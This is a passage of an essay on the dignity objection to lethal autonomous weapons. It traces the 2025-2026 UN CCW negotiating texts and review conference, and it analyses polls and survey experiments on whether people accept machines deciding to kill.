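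This would protect the soldier in the valley, but it does not cover the same weapons as the dignity objection. An autonomous weapon could still attack a tank and kill the crew without any human having decided about their deaths. If the soldier has been wronged because a machine decided that he should die, it is hard to see why the tank crew has not. The ban could also cover some weapons that Heyns was willing to accept, such as one that enters a building to find a particular commander whom a human has chosen. Its practical advantage is that it is easier to check whether a weapon targets people than whether a human deliberated enough.

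### The 2026 texts

From 2024 the GGE worked on a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version dated 18 December 2025, does not mention dignity. It includes a version of the Martens Clause but draws no conclusion from it about machines. Its only reference to ethics is in its advice to states to have a human assess their legal obligations and to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations".

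The same draft advised states to use the weapons only against "military objects". Read literally, this would have ruled out attacks on people, which is much of what proponents of the dignity objection want. But the draft's stated reason was to reduce harm to civilians and civilian property, so a state confident that its weapon could avoid such harm had little reason to accept the restriction.

Supporters of a stronger text tried to change this. In January, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, citing the loss of human dignity among other risks. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reported that the chair's revisions that month separated legal from ethical obligations. The draft that went to the final session, which began on 31 August, still included ethics. Human Rights Watch (2026) described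 paragraph 36 as requiring oversight that would let a human assess compliance with both legal obligations and ethical considerations. Days before the session, the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Irish Times, 2026).

In some of the debate that followed, delegates argued about definitions, but the substance of the dignity objection was at issue. An automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records them discussing when a human has chosen a target so specifically that the weapon no longer counts as autonomous. Norway thought "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" would be specific enough, but the trait of being an enemy combatant would not. This is close to Heyns's distinction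 between picking out a particular man and ordering a machine to attack any combatant in a valley. Norway also wanted the human to have determined the circumstances of the attack. Israel had earlier opposed the chair's proposal to mention the moment of engagement, because it thought the essential question was who determines the target.

Delegates also disagreed about which law should govern the weapons. In December 2021 states had already argued over whether to mention human rights law. This matters for dignity because the right to dignity is found in human rights law, and a text that refers only to the laws of war gives little basis for invoking it. At a later meeting that week, according to the United Nations transcript, Panama and Bangladesh defended a reference to "international law, in particular" the laws of war, and Bangladesh mentioned human rights obligations. Israel objected that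 this wording could bring in obligations from other bodies of law. The United Kingdom and Canada supported a US suggestion to refer to the international law applicable in armed conflict. That wording leaves open how far human rights law applies in armed conflict, which states dispute.

Panama came closest to the objection of principle by repeating the warning about a moral red line. But it then defended human control on the grounds that the rules on distinction and proportionality require human reasoning, and that someone must answer for war crimes. The ICRC told the same meeting that the laws of war require humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but do not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. An accurate and predictable machine could meet that requirement, so a text based on the laws of war alone will not guarantee the human decision that Heyns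 and Asaro wanted.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the report's definition covers weapons that can find, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator stepping in. When the chair presented the report to states the following week, he listed its main elements as the definition, the laws of war, control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. His summary, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, did not mention dignity or ethics. He described control and human judgement as ways to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", the wording the United States had favoured.

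Changes in the final week also weakened parts of the text that matter to people with purely pragmatic objections. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21, compared the report with the June draft and found that the group had removed a ban on using the weapons when nobody could anticipate and limit their effects, along with a limit on the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. The group had also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Portugal and Pakistan were among those who preferred the old order, because the new one could allow control without human involvement. At the preparatory meeting, Austria said the result was well below its expectations, while Russia said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that the weapons could help reduce the harm of war. If Russia is right about reducing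 harm, that answers a campaign about civilian casualties but not the dignity objection.

The report left the next step to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the following morning. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters of a binding agreement halfway through the week. Løvold's (2026) *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* described how the majority then gave way step by step. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to mentioning prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, states had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving its legal force undecided. The disputed wording that Løvold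 reported did not concern dignity or ethics.

The loss of the word "prohibitions" is especially serious for the dignity objection because existing law, as ordinarily read, permits an accurate machine to kill an enemy combatant, and only a new prohibition would change that. An instrument that merely clarified existing law could still meet some pragmatic objections by improving testing, training and accountability.

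Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would now have to work outside the CCW, as Rosert and Sauer had expected. Other UN forums have given more attention to ethics. In May 2025, states meeting outside the CCW held a session on ethical considerations, separate from those on law and humanitarian concerns, according to the programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). A treaty negotiated in such a forum would not need Russian or American consent to ban machines from targeting people, but it would bind either country only if that country joined.

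## Public opinion surveys and experiments

Surveys and experiments can show whether people share the dignity objection and whether hearing it would change their minds, but not whether it is sound, since a majority can be wrong about ethics. Both questions matter to campaigners, who cite public opposition to autonomous weapons as evidence of the "public conscience" in the Martens Clause. But people may oppose these weapons without sharing the dignity objection, for example because they expect the weapons to hit the wrong people.

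### What the polls found

The market research company Ipsos ran several international polls for opponents of the weapons. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* reported that opposition rose from 56% in January 2017 to 61% in a poll it released two years later. Countries differed widely, with 78% of Turks opposing the weapons and 50% of Indians supporting them. Opinion had hardly changed by December 2020, when 62% of people in 28 countries were opposed, 21% were in favour and 17% were unsure, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021).

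Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons. In the 2020 poll, about 66% of them said the weapons would cross a moral line, 53% that they would be unaccountable and 42% that they might malfunction (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 2023). That 66% is about 40% of everyone polled, a rough estimate of how many people agree with something like the dignity objection. It probably overstates principled opposition, because the percentages add up to well over 100, so many people gave several reasons, and someone who mentioned both morality and malfunctions might drop their opposition if the weapons became reliable.

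More recent surveys show a more permissive public. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. In every country the least popular was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. But its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom, and only slightly, at 3.89. The word "defence" may have raised its ratings. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was working on them.

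### Asking with or without a scenario

In 2016 two American political scientists, Charli Carpenter and Michael Horowitz, disagreed about what it means when support for autonomous weapons changes with the scenario described. Carpenter's 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans found that 55% opposed the weapons and nearly 40% of all respondents strongly opposed them, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*. She described no battlefield scenario and invited people to explain their answers in their own words. Horowitz asked a similar question and got a similar result, with 48% opposed and 38% in favour. He then gave other respondents scenarios in which the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives, and support rose. He concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience.

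Carpenter replied on the blog Duck of Minerva that Horowitz's leading questions had shaped his results. He had tested scenarios that favoured the weapons but none in which they malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians. She also argued that he had not measured conscience, because conscience is meant to restrain people from doing what is merely useful. She drew a comparison with torture, which most Americans continued to oppose during the Bush administration even when pollsters described a ticking bomb.

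In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) answered that a question without a scenario isn't neutral either. It mixes views about autonomy with views about weapons, so a pacifist who opposes all weapons counts as an opponent of autonomous ones. Many respondents also know too little to have a settled opinion, and in real debates they will hear politicians and campaigners describe the weapons favourably or unfavourably. In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode et al. (2024) later found a similar lack of knowledge in France, India, Japan and the United States, although most respondents supported regulation.

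Carpenter's method is better for learning people's reasons. Opponents in her survey tended to cite moral principles and some dystopian fears, while supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. She wrote on the site Good Authority that few supporters mentioned foreign civilians. But researchers can't find out whether an objection is principled without telling people how well the weapon performs. Horowitz's scenarios were not ideal for this purpose because they appealed largely to national interest. A closer test of the dignity objection would ask people about a machine that kills fewer innocent people.

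### A choice between two drones

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran such a test in June 2022 with 999 American adults. Participants read about a UN-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The force had learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander could send a remote-controlled drone, whose human pilot would choose the target, or an autonomous drone, whose computer program would choose it without further human input. Either drone would keep the troops out of danger but might mistake civilians for insurgents. Participants then said which drone the commander should use, and those who answered "neither" had to pick one anyway.

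The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the story. They reported that 7% of the control group chose the autonomous drone. The other shares in the table follow from their published odds ratios and group sizes.

| Version | What participants learned | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about the size of the risk | 7% |
| Equal risk | Both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents | 14% |
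| Equal risk and responsibility | The risks were equal, and officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians | 16% |
| Unequal risk | The remote-controlled drone was modestly more likely to make this mistake | 62% |
| Highly unequal risk | The remote-controlled drone was much more likely to make this mistake | 67% |

The largest change was between equal and unequal risk. When the autonomous drone was modestly more accurate, the odds of choosing it (the number of people who chose it divided by the number who didn't) rose about tenfold. Mentioning accountable officers made no significant difference.

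Much of the initial aversion seems to have come from a pragmatic objection, the assumption that the autonomous drone would make more mistakes. Most people in the control group who chose the remote-controlled drone gave reasons of this kind. In a separate sample of 300, people who received no figures guessed that the risk of hitting the wrong target was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one.

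But 86% chose the human pilot when the risks were equal. Since this choice put no additional civilians at risk, it shows only that most people wanted a human to decide when all else was equal. A third chose the pilot even when he was much more likely to kill civilians, only slightly fewer than when the gap in accuracy was smaller. Some of this third may regard a human decision as an absolute requirement. Others may have disbelieved or misread the figures, so a third is best treated as an upper limit on the share of committed objectors in this scenario.

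People who changed their choice may have been following a consistent principle. Someone who thinks saving lives can outweigh dignity should choose the pilot when the risks are equal, but may choose the machine when it spares enough civilians. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that most Americans treat dignity as an absolute bar to using such weapons, but it can't distinguish people who gave dignity some weight from people who gave it none.

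### Measuring concern for dignity

The researchers also tried to measure concern about dignity directly. A month later, 836 of the same people rated, on a six-point scale, their agreement that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity", that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans", and that executing prisoners with an autonomous machine would violate their dignity more seriously. The researchers averaged each person's three ratings into a score. People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, even after the researchers controlled for politics, attitudes to robots and approval of drone strikes.

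This is weak evidence that concern for dignity causes opposition. The researchers didn't experimentally vary people's concern for dignity, so some other trait could explain both answers. People also rated the statements after choosing a drone, and may have wanted their ratings to be consistent with their choice. The second statement is a particular problem because it nearly restates the choice it is supposed to predict. Someone who thinks only humans should kill humans will prefer the human pilot, whether or not they are thinking of dignity. The first statement is only loosely related to the choice, since a person can want terrorists treated decently without caring who flies the drone. The result also disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the American population more closely.

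Dignity scores did not significantly predict the choice in the two groups where the autonomous drone was more accurate. The researchers concluded that many people will set the concern aside for even a modest gain in accuracy. That is reasonable, but each of these groups had fewer than 200 people, so a weaker connection could have gone undetected.

### The objection without the word

In another survey, the same researchers asked 1,037 Americans to compare the two drones directly. 71% saw no difference between them in terms of human dignity, but 41% thought that killing by the computer program was less ethical than killing by the pilot. Those who thought it less ethical were more likely to prefer the remote-controlled drone, while those who thought it less dignified were not. In the main experiment, no one used the word "dignity" or mentioned treating people as objects when explaining their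 choice in writing.

The public may still share the objection without using the word "dignity". One participant wrote that killing people "needs to be done by human hands", which is close to Asaro's demand for a human decision. Another wrote that "humans have compassion, computers don't", which is the start of the argument from mercy. The 71% may also have thought that being blown up by any drone is undignified, much as Sharkey argued that other weapons offend against dignity too. The argument about treating people as objects gets the least support here, since it depends most on the word "dignity", which no participant volunteered.

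Jungherr and colleagues measured principled opposition without using the word "dignity". They asked whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, whether autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and whether using them is morally unacceptable. People who agreed more strongly rated the fully autonomous defence system lower (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), but their average rating of all six military uses was hardly different (−0.02). One would expect this pattern if people object to machines deciding to kill rather than to military AI in general. But these statements, too, nearly restate the opposition they are used to predict, so it is surprising that the connection was not stronger. Believing that AI benefits society predicted ratings of the autonomous system much better (0.74).

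People can be morally convinced that armies must not use these weapons for a pragmatic reason, such as certainty that they will kill civilians. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) therefore separated how morally convinced people are from whether they object to the weapon itself or to its results. In two American surveys, they found that moral conviction was common, but that opponents had varied reasons and some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. The 41% who thought killing by computer less ethical therefore probably include both people who object to the weapon itself and people who object to its results.

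### Beyond Americans and terrorists

The drone experiment had two limits. All the participants were American, and the targets were insurgents from a notorious terrorist group, which may have made people more willing to use any effective weapon. Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann addressed both limits in *Mind over Metal*, which reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plans before collecting the data. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarised the results in February 2026.

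The researchers varied what they told people about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk affected people similarly in all four countries. The type of enemy made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than elsewhere. These findings make it much harder to dismiss the earlier result as peculiar to Americans or to scenarios about terrorists. The study adds little about dignity itself, because it did not vary people's exposure to an argument about dignity.

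### Would dignity persuade the public?

Rosert and Sauer predicted that arguments about dignity would win more public support than arguments about civilians. Many people do react morally, and opponents of autonomous weapons in the Ipsos polls most often chose the reason that such weapons cross a moral line. But when Americans explained their choice of drone in their own words, they worried mainly that the machine would hit the wrong people, which favours the argument about civilians.

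The public may stop accepting an argument from dignity as sensors improve, even if better sensors can't refute it. Many people who wanted a human pilot when the risks were equal would evidently have accepted the machine if it were modestly safer. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka thought that warnings about indiscriminate machines might win support in the short run but would lose it if the technology improved. They recommended combining those warnings with arguments that automated killing is inherently immoral.

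People can have lasting aversions to particular kinds of weapon. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, asked 1,046 Americans to judge military strikes that differed in weapon, effectiveness and expected civilian deaths. Respondents often preferred a conventional strike to a chemical, biological or nuclear one that was more effective or would kill fewer people. The study did not include autonomous weapons, and the drone experiment gives little sign that most Americans feel as strongly about them yet. A ban might strengthen public aversion to autonomous weapons, but campaigners would have to win the ban before that could help them.

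None of these experiments tested Rosert and Sauer's prediction directly. To do so, researchers would have to give some people the argument from dignity and others the argument about civilians, then compare how strongly each group opposed the weapons before and after learning that the machine was more accurate. They should also try the dignity argument with and without the word "dignity", since "a machine should not decide who dies" may well persuade people who see no difference in dignity between two drones.

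Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered a plan to ask about 1,500 Americans how much better an AI system would have to perform before they accepted it. Autonomous weapons are one of two subjects. The offered improvements range from 1% to 100%, and the researchers count the people who refuse every one. A separate question is about human dignity. The results could show how many people treat their objection as absolute and whether they connect it with dignity, but not whether hearing the dignity argument would persuade anyone else.
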